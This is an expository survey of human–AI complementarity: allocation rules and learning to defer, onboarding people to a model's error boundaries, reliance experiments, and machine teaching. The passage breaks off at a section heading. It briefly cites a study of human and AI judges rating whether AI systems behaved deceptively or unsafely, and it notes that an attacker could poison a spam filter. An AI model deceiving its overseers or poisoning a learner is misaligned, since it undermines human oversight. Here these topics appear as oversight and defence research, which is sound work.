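# Teaching people where an AI fails, compared with training an AI to defer to people

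## Who should answer, the person or the model

Human–AI complementarity means that a person and an AI model do better together than either does alone. It is possible because people and models tend to make mistakes on different cases. A radiologist and an image classifier might each misread one scan in ten, but if they misread different scans, a clinic that knew which to believe on each scan would make fewer mistakes than either. Two lines of research pursue this gain. One teaches the person where a fixed model fails. The other trains the model instead, either to hand over the cases the person handles better or to give advice suited to that person.

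Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, report that people generally do better with a strong model's help than without it, but that in the vast majority of experiments the team still did worse than the model alone. Such a team does not count as complementary, because it outperforms the person but not the model.

The person and the model make different mistakes because they have different information or different abilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who may know that a patient has stopped taking their tablets when the electronic record doesn't show it. Researchers use the term "side information" for what the person knows about a case that the model isn't given. The model can also have information the person lacks, as when a car's laser sensors pick up things the driver cannot see. Even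 when both have the same X-ray, a network trained on a huge set of past images will process it differently from a person with years of experience on the wards.

### The team loss

Suppose that the person and the model can each answer every case, and that for each case x exactly one of the two answers counts. An allocation rule q(x) settles which. If q(x) = 1 the team uses the model's answer, and if q(x) = 0 it uses the person's. (Papers also call this rule a rejector, an integrator or a triage policy, and they disagree about which party gets the 1.) The team's loss is

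L = E[q(x)·1(model wrong) + (1 − q(x))·1(person wrong)]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all the cases the team will meet. So L is just the share of cases that the team gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use this loss for a system in which a machine decides who answers. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, use very nearly the same one for a person who makes that decision in their own head.

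Let m(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on case x, and h(x) the probability that the person is. The expected loss on that case is q(x)·m(x) + (1 − q(x))·h(x), which equals h(x) + q(x)·(m(x) − h(x)). Only the second term depends on q, so the best q is 1 where m(x) is smaller than h(x) and 0 where it is larger, which means each case goes to whoever is more likely to be right about it.

When the person's time is limited, cases compete for it, so they can no longer be assigned independently. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that for any fixed model the best rule still compares the person's and the model's error rates on each case, but gives the case to the person only if the person's advantage exceeds a threshold that depends on how much work they can take.

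The rule compares the model with the person, so a model that is very unsure of its answer should sometimes answer anyway. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. If the model passed those cases to the doctor because it was unsure, the team would do worse.

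### An example: road images by day and by night

One example task is to decide whether each of 1,000 road images, 600 from daytime and 400 from night, contains a traffic light. The numbers in this example are invented, but the task resembles one in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), where people worked with a real detector.

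| | Images | Model right | Person right | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 600 | 570 (95%) | 480 (80%) | Model: 570 |
| Night | 400 | 240 (60%) | 340 (85%) | Person: 340 |
| All | 1,000 | 810 (81%) | 820 (82%) | 910 (91%) |

The model alone scores 81% and the person alone 82%. If the model answers by day and the person answers by night, the team scores 91%, with L down to 0.09. The team's error rate is half the person's, though neither the person nor the model has become better at spotting traffic lights.

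Dividing the images badly can also do harm. If a team reverses the rule, so that the person handles the day images and the model handles the night ones, it gets 480 + 240 = 720 images right, or 72%, well below what either gets alone. A team that follows the right rule four times in five, both by day and by night, gets about 87%. If the person has time for only 200 images, the team does best when all 200 are night images, and it then gets 86%.

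The 91% is the best score for a rule based only on whether it is day or night. An oracle that knew, for each image, whether the person or the model was right would fail only where both were wrong. If their mistakes were independent within each group, that would be 6 daytime images and 24 night ones, for a score of 97%. Papers often quote the oracle's score as the room for improvement, but it is an upper limit that may be out of reach for any rule working from the image alone.

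When the person and the model are both wrong, choosing between them cannot help. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 cases, of which the model gets 13 wrong, the person 15, and both together 5. Choosing the right answer whenever either has it would remove 8 of the model's 13 errors but not the other 5. To fix any of those, the team has to reach an answer that neither member started with. For example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour, the model finds no tumour, and by pooling what they know they correctly diagnose a benign one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this possibility in its definition of complementarity, but the rule q leaves it out. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues defined collaborating with the model as a third option, besides using or ignoring it, but left it for future work. Most of the research on allocation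 has the same gap, so L describes choosing between two answers reasonably well but only partly covers two parties thinking together.

### What each approach holds fixed

Onboarding is training that teaches a person, before they use a particular AI, when to rely on it. The model stays fixed, and q is a rule in the person's head. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag call this rule the person's mental model of the AI. In plain terms, a mental model is a set of beliefs about when the AI is right, and the rule follows from those beliefs. They also assume that the person's own skill at the task does not change, so the teaching changes only q. For the road images, a course would succeed if people left it believing that they should trust the AI by day but not at night. Choosing the examples for such a course is a problem in machine teaching, the study of which examples best bring a given learner to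 a target that the teacher already knows.

Learning to defer reverses this. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and a machine computes q. The model and the rule are usually trained together, using a record of the person's past decisions. Counting errors gives a function that is hard to minimise, so training minimises a surrogate loss, which is easier. If the night images go to the person, the model can get worse at night without making the team less accurate. When the model's capacity is limited, the team may therefore do better if training trades accuracy on night images for accuracy on day images.

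In a third arrangement, the person makes the final decision, as some laws require, and designers train the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who either accepts the model's recommendation or spends time solving the case unaided. They train the model to maximize the value of the team's final decisions rather than its own accuracy. That value accounts for the person's effort and the penalty for mistakes. Here q is again in the person's head, but the designers take the person's way of deciding as given and train the model to suit it.

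The information q can use also depends on whether a person or a machine applies it. A person deciding whether to trust the model can use side information, for instance that the lights on this stretch of road have been switched off for repairs. A computed rule can use only what the machine has access to, but it can draw on thousands of past cases in which someone recorded who was right, and it applies in the same way to the last image of a shift as to the first.

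### Why the gain is hard to collect

To collect the 9 or 10 points, someone (or something) must know where both parties go wrong, and must then act on it.

Knowing when a model fails means knowing its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues named it in their 2019 paper. The more familiar decision boundary separates the cases where the model answers yes from those where it answers no. In the road example, the error boundary runs roughly between day and night, but the model also fails on 30 daytime images and succeeds on 240 night ones. The night images form an error region, a group of similar cases on which the model is often wrong.

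Someone who knew only the overall accuracies, 81% and 82%, would have no reason to prefer the person or the model on any particular image. Knowing the model's error boundary is not enough either, because the person also needs a fair idea of their own weak spots. If they scored 50% on night images, the model should answer those, even though it scores only 60%. Hemmer and colleagues point to evidence that people struggle to judge their own abilities against an AI's. Most real error regions also lack a label as plain as "night".

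A person with wrong beliefs about a model may overrely on it, using its answer when it is wrong, or underrely on it, rejecting its answer when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns that frequent agreement with an accurate system isn't necessarily a good sign, because the person may just be complying. To rely on the model appropriately, the person must be able to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.

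*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured both errors among teams answering questions with two AI systems to consult. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AIs misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right. Both averages are low, but when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. The paper gives 0% as the ideal for both rates, which is again the oracle's standard. The best day-and-night rule accepts 30 wrong answers from the model by day and sets aside 240 right ones at night, though the person also gets at least 180 of those 240 right. Some overreliance and underreliance will remain under any rule that must be applied without knowing which answer is correct, so a count of these errors does not by itself show that the person has a bad rule.

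Mozannar, Lee and colleagues treat finding the best rule for who should answer and getting people to follow it as separate problems, the first for machine learning and the second for the study of how people use computers. Some evidence suggests the second is harder. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues ran classification experiments with a model that was better than the people. People and the model together did better than the model alone when the model delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the model. Dislike of algorithms does not seem to have been the reason, since according to the working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy the researchers had given them and still delegated badly.

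The evidence on whether a machine should always compute q is also mixed. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied the grading of eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%, and the best division of the work between them lowered it to about 3.5%. Part of that gain came from having several doctors look at the images the algorithm did not take, and not only from choosing the better reader. The gain also depended on estimating how likely the doctors and the algorithm were to err on each image.

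More recent attempts have failed at making those estimates. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and AI judgements on 3,957 items, many of them about whether an AI system had behaved deceptively or unsafely. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%. The people were right on another 12.7% where Sonnet was wrong, so a rule that always chose the right source when either was right would have scored 78.0%. The researchers then tried routing rules, mostly based on confidence, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

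Some of that shortfall arises because no possible rule could match an oracle, though the study's results don't show how much. But the confidence scores were also weak. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were compared, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the human committees, with agreement among members used as the measure of confidence, the figure was 64%. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) found a related pattern in image classification. The gain from teaming was 2.1% where the person's and the model's confidence tracked their own mistakes about equally well, and 5.8% where they differed most on this, presumably because it is then clearer whose confidence to believe.

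## What people learn about a model's errors from experience, descriptions and tutorials

Most people who work with an AI get no special training in where it fails. They learn by using it, or from an accuracy figure or a short guide. These ordinary methods are the baseline that more elaborate ones have to improve on, and they tend to leave people with a rough idea of how good a model is but a poor idea of where it goes wrong.

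### How human–AI teams do on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (0.07 to 0.39).

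That average combines two opposite results. When people did better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people by a g of 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. A person made the final decision in over 95% of these systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. Another possible reason is that people keep most of their own answers, so the combination performs near their own level. That level is the benchmark when people are better than the AI, but well below the benchmark when the AI is better.

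Showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, two heavily studied aids, made no significant difference. The effect was −0.27 for tasks that ask for a choice among fixed options, where an allocation rule fits best. For tasks that ask people to create something, it was +0.19, but with only 34 comparisons that figure is compatible with no effect. Only three experiments decided in advance which parts of the task the person and the AI would each do, too few to tell whether that works better.

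Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report much the same pattern for generative AI, based on 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The 0.35 figure is also based on just 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone. Even so, the shortfall is probably real, because it appears in two nearly separate bodies of research on quite different kinds of AI.

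Combinations did better on both benchmarks when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. Both results come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain them.

An average over hundreds of experiments can't show whether teams fall short because people don't know where the AI fails or because they don't act on what they know.

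### Learning from the model's mistakes

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an AI's error boundary by building a game in which that boundary is the only thing to learn. Players from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk watch objects pass along an assembly line and decide which are defective. A simulated AI called Marvin recommends an answer for each one. A player who accepts the recommendation earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 if Marvin is wrong. The player can instead press a button that always finds the right answer but pays nothing. What makes an object defective is random, so skill at the task doesn't matter. If p is the probability that Marvin is right about a given kind of object, accepting earns money on average only when 4p is greater than 16(1 − p), which means p must be above 80%. After each choice, the player sees the result.

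Marvin's errors follow a rule, and the researchers varied how simple the rule was. A simple rule might make Marvin fail on red squares, and a harder one on both red squares and small circles. Different players got equivalent rules built from different features, so that the result wouldn't depend on colour being easier to notice than size. Players earned less with the two-part rule. They also generally earned less when the objects had more features, because there were more possible rules to consider. With the number of features held constant, players earned more when the rule named more of them, which the researchers attributed to the errors being more specific.

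One player, for example, had to learn that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. The player worked out that Marvin was wrong about small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those too, then made another mistake on a red one before recognising that both colours were a problem. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45, which is a long time to learn a rule with two features and no exceptions when there is feedback after every round. Each wrongly accepted answer cost the player 16 cents, but learning this way in a hospital would mean accepting wrong diagnoses.

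Players found it harder to learn when to trust Marvin if the rule for its errors had exceptions. Marvin had one chance of erring on objects that fit the rule and another on all other objects. When these were 100% and 0%, the rule had no exceptions. When the first was lowered to 85% or 70% and the second stayed at 0%, players still improved with practice. With 85% and 15%, about half of the players chose the best action, and that share barely rose. The payoffs may partly explain this. If Marvin errs on 15% of the objects that don't fit the rule, accepting its answer on them earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average instead of 4, so a player who stopped accepting Marvin's answers altogether lost little.

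Real models nearly always make errors both inside and outside any category a person could define, so the condition in which people learned least is also the most realistic. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove those who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look somewhat easier than it was.

A sensible player of this game treats each error as evidence about one kind of object, but people using a real tool may treat an error as evidence about the whole tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. Before seeing each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents for each correct guess. The researchers arranged for the tool to make one, three or five errors, either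 on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. A random price decided whether they got to use it, and they paid that price rather than their bid, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, and both drops were statistically significant. The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more. A questionnaire on how much people expected AI to help them showed some sign of this, but the bids did not.

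The bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and who expected the same error rate on the new diagrams as on the ones they had just watched, would value a try at 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, and doubts about doing so could explain why the bids were low overall. It is harder to explain that way why the bids fell so little as errors increased. Perhaps people combined what they saw with opinions about AI that they already held, and ten diagrams weren't enough to change those opinions much.

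A mean bid measures how much people rely on a tool overall. It doesn't show whether people who watched the tool fail on complex diagrams then bid less for complex diagrams in particular, which is what matters for dividing up the work. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with a tool whose failures are unlike a person's as long as the pattern is clear. For example, a calculator doesn't confuse people, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. In their experiment, both patterns of error were about equally easy to spot, which may be why difficulty made so little difference.

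### From one answer to the next

No one can test a general-purpose model on every question, so users guess how it will do on new questions from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured those guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from two standard test collections, whose 79 tasks range from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

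For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change it, and used more of those. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. When a model got a basic question about colour right, people didn't change their view of whether it could do hard chemistry, but they were more likely to do so when it got the colour question wrong.

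Inferring from one correct answer that related answers will also be correct is sensible with a human expert but unreliable with a language model. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but lost track in another with almost the same wording.

A more capable model can therefore give its users more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may well trust it with all of mathematics, and will then get more wrong answers than from the first model, which they trust only with arithmetic.

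They looked for the same effect in eight real language models, using BERT to predict what people would believe after seeing one answer. If b is the predicted belief that a model will get a question right, the score for that question is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. They then scaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, and setting it to 99 represents one who wants to be 99% sure before relying on it. For the first user, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For the second, it had the worst, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

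The reversal rests on a gap of about one point, so it would be unwise to read much into GPT-4 coming last. The level of the scores is more informative. With α at 99, nearly the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 means that people would have given the model a better than 60% chance of correctly answering questions it was about to fail. This was roughly true of all eight models. The beliefs are predictions from a single observed answer, whereas a regular user would have seen many, and the models are now old. Still, one answer evidently gave people very little idea of where the model would fail next.

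All these experiments showed people whether the AI had been right. At work, people often get that information late or never. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin ran three randomised experiments on what people do without it. They found that people judge the model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This makes some sense, because an answer that a confident person shares is more likely to be right. But people need the model most when they are unsure, and its agreement with them on other cases is little evidence of how well it does then. Judging by agreement also favours a model that makes the same mistakes as its user, although such a model can help that user least.

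### Telling people where the model fails

Someone who already knows a model's weak spots can write them down. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another had an AI's answers, and a third had those answers plus, on certain cases, a line of text giving the AI's accuracy for cases of that type. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control exactly where it made errors.

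| Type of case | Cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group, no description | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| First weak group | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Second weak group | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 30 | 22 | 8 |

In the review task, the AI was weak on reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, it was weak on two similar kinds of wren and two similar kinds of woodpecker. Everyone who had the AI's help was told it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of these 30 cases.

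People with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and about 8 on birds (0 to 16). On satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate, the difference was not significant. People with the AI but no descriptions did not do significantly better than people working alone on any task. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly on any task between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had it without them, so the experiment does not show that the descriptions caused the gain. Most groups had fewer than 25 people left after exclusions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

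The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people with no AI, which suggests that they trusted its mistakes. With the descriptions, people no longer did worse. On reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference in the weak groups, even though those were the cases they described. The gain over working alone came from the main group, which Cabrera and colleagues take as a sign that people rely more on an AI in other cases once they know where it is weak.

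On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. A review is either fake or genuine, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A reader who knew nothing about fake reviews could therefore have accepted the AI's answer wherever there was no description, reversed it wherever there was one, and scored 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%. The screen showed nearly everything needed to work out this rule, but people didn't follow it. They may not have thought of reversing the AI's answer when its accuracy was low, or they may have preferred their own judgment, although it was barely better than chance. On birds, where people could tell the species apart once warned, people and the AI together reached 90%, above both the AI's 73% and the people's own 81%.

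So a warning helps most when the person has a better way to handle the case. People also need time to learn to use warnings. On reviews, people with descriptions began no better than people with the AI alone and improved by about 0.6 points per case over the session. This was an easy version of the problem, because each description appeared beside the case it applied to. Someone who had read the same facts the day before would have had to remember them and notice when they applied.

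A description of a model's errors is also only as reliable as the data behind it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) point out in *To Err Is AI!* that models perform differently on data unlike their training data, so accuracy figures from one dataset can mislead on another. They propose teaching people when to rely on an AI by having them debug it. Cabrera and colleagues drew some of the groups of inputs on which a model does poorly from published research on how models fail. For a new model, someone would first have to identify these groups.

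### Teaching people what the model knows

A tutorial can also try to teach people the patterns that a model has found. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tried this with real models that detect fake hotel reviews. The main model, a simple classifier that weighs individual words, was right on 86% of reviews. One pattern it found was that the word "Chicago" suggests a fake, apparently because people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city, whereas real guests mention particular places.

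In the first of three experiments, 480 people either had no training or took one of five tutorials, then judged whether 20 reviews were fake, without help from the AI. One tutorial listed guidelines from scientific papers, such as that fake reviews have more superlatives and fewer details about the room. Three used ten example reviews with the telling words highlighted, and differed in how the researchers picked the examples. The fifth combined guidelines and examples. After any of the tutorials, people were right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than the untrained group. Only the guidelines and the randomly picked examples were significantly better than no training, and no tutorial was significantly better than another.

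People liked the tutorials more than the results warranted. Of those who took one, 74% called it useful. That rose to 90% for the tutorial combining guidelines and examples, although it did no better than the rest. In a smaller study with 16 students, all 12 who saw examples were puzzled about why the highlighted words should matter. One couldn't find "a rhyme or reason" in them, and many just memorised words.

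Help during the task improved accuracy more than the tutorials did. In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial. Highlighting words in each new review, with one colour for signs of a fake and another for signs of a genuine review, raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the model's answer, even with a statement that the model was about 86% accurate, did not significantly improve accuracy further. People shown both could have scored about 86% by copying the model's answers. Of the 320 people with coloured highlights, 26 outscored the model on their 20 reviews, though with so few reviews some would do so by luck.

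The third experiment gives the fairest test of training, because it compared trained and untrained people who had the same highlights. Training helped with each of three kinds of highlight. The effect was statistically significant, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's scores, while the kind of highlight accounted for 13%. Highlights from the simple classifier helped more than those from a neural network that was more accurate (91%) but harder to understand.

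These tutorials taught people to judge reviews, but little about when to believe the model. The model happened to have classified all ten examples in each tutorial correctly, so nobody could have learned from them where it fails. The training lowered h(x), the person's own chance of error in the team loss, but did not change q. A person who learns the model's habits may also pick up its mistakes, which is a risk of this kind of training. Lai and colleagues concluded that tutorials need to cover a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. We can't tell from their comparison of random and selected examples whether carefully chosen examples of a model's failures would do better.

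### Teaching people how AI works

A more general course would teach machine learning itself, in the hope that people who understand the technology will use any model more wisely. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied this approach for people with no technical background in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. But understanding may not be enough. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) compared people at five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning. People followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task unaided, were shown that the system had very low confidence, and had the expertise to understand what that meant.

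*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports a large online study in which people played a cooperative game with an AI agent. Players who won more often had better estimates of what the agent could do, although this may be because good players notice more. The paper similarly concludes that people need to study how a system behaves, and that knowing the underlying technology is not enough.

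Explaining how a system works may even make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter under time pressure with an AI writing assistant. Half first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. Those who saw the explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions and left more grammatical errors in their letters.

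The researchers had predicted the opposite. In their pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant works were faulty, compared with 22% for the others. The main experiment reversed this pattern, which shows how unstable results from small groups can be, and its 48 participants were also a small group. Still, any fluent writer could have caught the mistakes without knowing anything about AI. If the main result holds up, the likely reason is that the explanation made people comfortable, so they checked less.

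### Showing therapists similar cases

Professionals can already do the task, but they need to learn how far to trust a particular system. Cai and colleagues studied the onboarding needs of medical practitioners in *Hello AI* (2019). Lee, Ng and colleagues followed this up in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* (2024), first asking ten therapists who treat stroke patients what would help. The therapists wanted a quick way to check whether the AI's answers were correct. They also wanted to know what the similar patients in the data were like, how much therapists had agreed about those patients, and how well the AI reproduced a therapist's scores. They ranked similar cases first among three kinds of explanation for onboarding, though only narrowly.

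The researchers then built a system that uses a real neural network, trained on 300 videos of 15 stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. For a new patient, a therapist can look up the most similar past cases and see how the AI did on each. Sixteen therapists used two versions of the system, one with these cases and one without. Both versions showed which features of the movement had most influenced the AI's answer. With each version, a therapist assessed eight patients, first unaided and then after seeing the AI's answer, which was right for four patients and wrong for four. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed problems and false alarms.

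| | Without similar cases: unaided, then with AI | With similar cases: unaided, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 81, then 78 | 86, then 84 |
| AI right | 84, then 88 | 87, then 88 |
| AI wrong | 79, then 68 | 86, then 79 |

The AI made the therapists slightly worse in both versions, largely because the study was designed so that the AI was wrong on half of the patients, which is much more often than it is in general. When the AI was wrong, therapists did 11 points worse without the similar cases and 7 points worse with them, which Lee and colleagues read as a reduction in overreliance. But when the AI was right, therapists gained 4 points without the similar cases and only 1 with them. With the similar cases, therapists seem to have followed the AI less whether it was right or wrong, rather than learning when to follow it.

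Other figures in the study suggest an even smaller effect. The researchers counted 89.6% of final decisions as right with the similar cases and 88.9% without. (Their discussion gives the gap as 2.7%, but the results table has 0.7.) With 16 therapists making eight final assessments each, 0.7 points is about one assessment. The therapists also scored 5 points higher in the version with similar cases before they had seen the AI's answers, so the two conditions were not evenly matched. Assessments did take less time with the similar cases, averaging 45 seconds compared with 60.

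The therapists also chose which similar cases to open and how many. Two people using the same system could therefore form different ideas of where it fails, depending on which of its mistakes they happened to open.

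## Machine teaching: choosing examples for a learner

The therapists in Lee and colleagues' study chose for themselves which past cases to look at. Someone who already knew where the system went wrong could have used machine teaching to pick the cases for them. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, framed this as finding the best training set, given a learning algorithm and a target model. This reverses ordinary machine learning, which starts with data and looks for a model that fits them.

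A teacher who already knows the answer may still need to choose examples to teach it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who can tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones but cannot transfer that ability directly to a student, so the geologist has to choose some rocks to show the student.

### The teaching problem

For a learner that fits a model to data, Zhu and colleagues write the problem like this:

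choose D to minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η·|D|

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises Σ loss(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖² over the examples (x, y) in D.

Here D is the set of examples, |D| is how many there are, θ* is the target, θ̂ is what the learner learns, and η is the penalty for each extra example. The problem has two levels because the learner is also solving a problem, which is to find the θ that best fits the examples, with a penalty λ that pulls θ towards zero. The teacher can affect θ̂ only by choosing D, so the teacher must be able to predict the θ̂ that the learner would reach from any set of examples.

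The same structure works for other learners and other goals. The teacher can replace the distance from the target with another measure of how badly the lesson went, such as the learner's error rate on a test. The teacher can also penalize examples that are harder for a student to take in. For a training session of a set length, the teacher can limit the lesson to, say, 20 examples and look for the set that leaves the learner with the fewest errors. For a lesson on when to rely on an AI, the target would be a good allocation rule.

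"Machine teaching" also has a nearly opposite meaning, in which people teach machines. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, and Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*, both use the term this way. Simard and colleagues study how to make the human teachers more effective, because they want many more people to be able to build machine-learning systems. In onboarding, the student is a person, but the mathematics above doesn't depend on who the teacher and student are. It also covers an attacker who sends a spam filter emails designed to teach it to let certain spam through.

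### How few examples are enough

Suppose 1,000 road images are sorted by brightness, and a model fails on every image darker than some cut and succeeds on every brighter one. The learner knows there is a single cut but not where it is. A teacher who knows the location can show the learner the brightest image on which the model fails and the darkest on which it succeeds. These two images are neighbours, so only one cut fits them, and two examples would also be enough for a million images.

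A learner who has no teacher but can ask about any image can start in the middle and halve the possibilities with each answer. With 1,000 images, the cut can be in any of 1,001 places, counting the two ends, so 10 questions are enough (2¹⁰ is 1,024). For n images, the learner needs about log₂(n) questions. A learner who sees images at random can't be sure of the cut until the images on both sides of it have appeared, which takes about 667 images on average even if none repeats. In a continuous version from Zhu and colleagues, a learner who has to place a cut on a line from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 0.001 needs around 1,000 random examples or 10 questions, but still only two examples from a teacher.

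Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a general measure of how hard something is to teach. Take a class C of possible rules. For each rule c, find the shortest list of labelled examples that c fits and no other rule in the class does. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the longest of these lists:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (the length of the shortest list that singles out c)

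The teaching dimension for the cuts is 2. Goldman and Kearns required each list of examples to work for any learner whose rule agrees with all the examples so far. This prevents what they call collusion, where the teacher and learner agree on a code beforehand, such as showing the seventh image to mean the seventh rule.

Some very simple classes are hard to teach. Suppose there are 50 kinds of image, and the learner believes that the model fails either on exactly one kind or on none. If the model fails on one kind, a single example of that failure is enough to teach the learner which kind it is. If it never fails, the teacher has to show a success on all 50 kinds, because each success rules out only one alternative. The class has 51 rules and a teaching dimension of 50, which Goldman and Kearns showed is the highest possible for a class of that size. Without the rule that the model never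 fails, the teaching dimension would be 1.

Even a knowledgeable teacher may need many examples. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the number needed to teach logical formulas built only from "and" and "or" can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The two-example lesson also depends on a very capable learner. A person who sees two almost identical street scenes, one labelled a failure and the other a success, may not notice that one is slightly darker and may blame the failure on a parked van. The most informative examples for an ideal learner are often the ones people find most confusing.

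### Choosing examples one at a time

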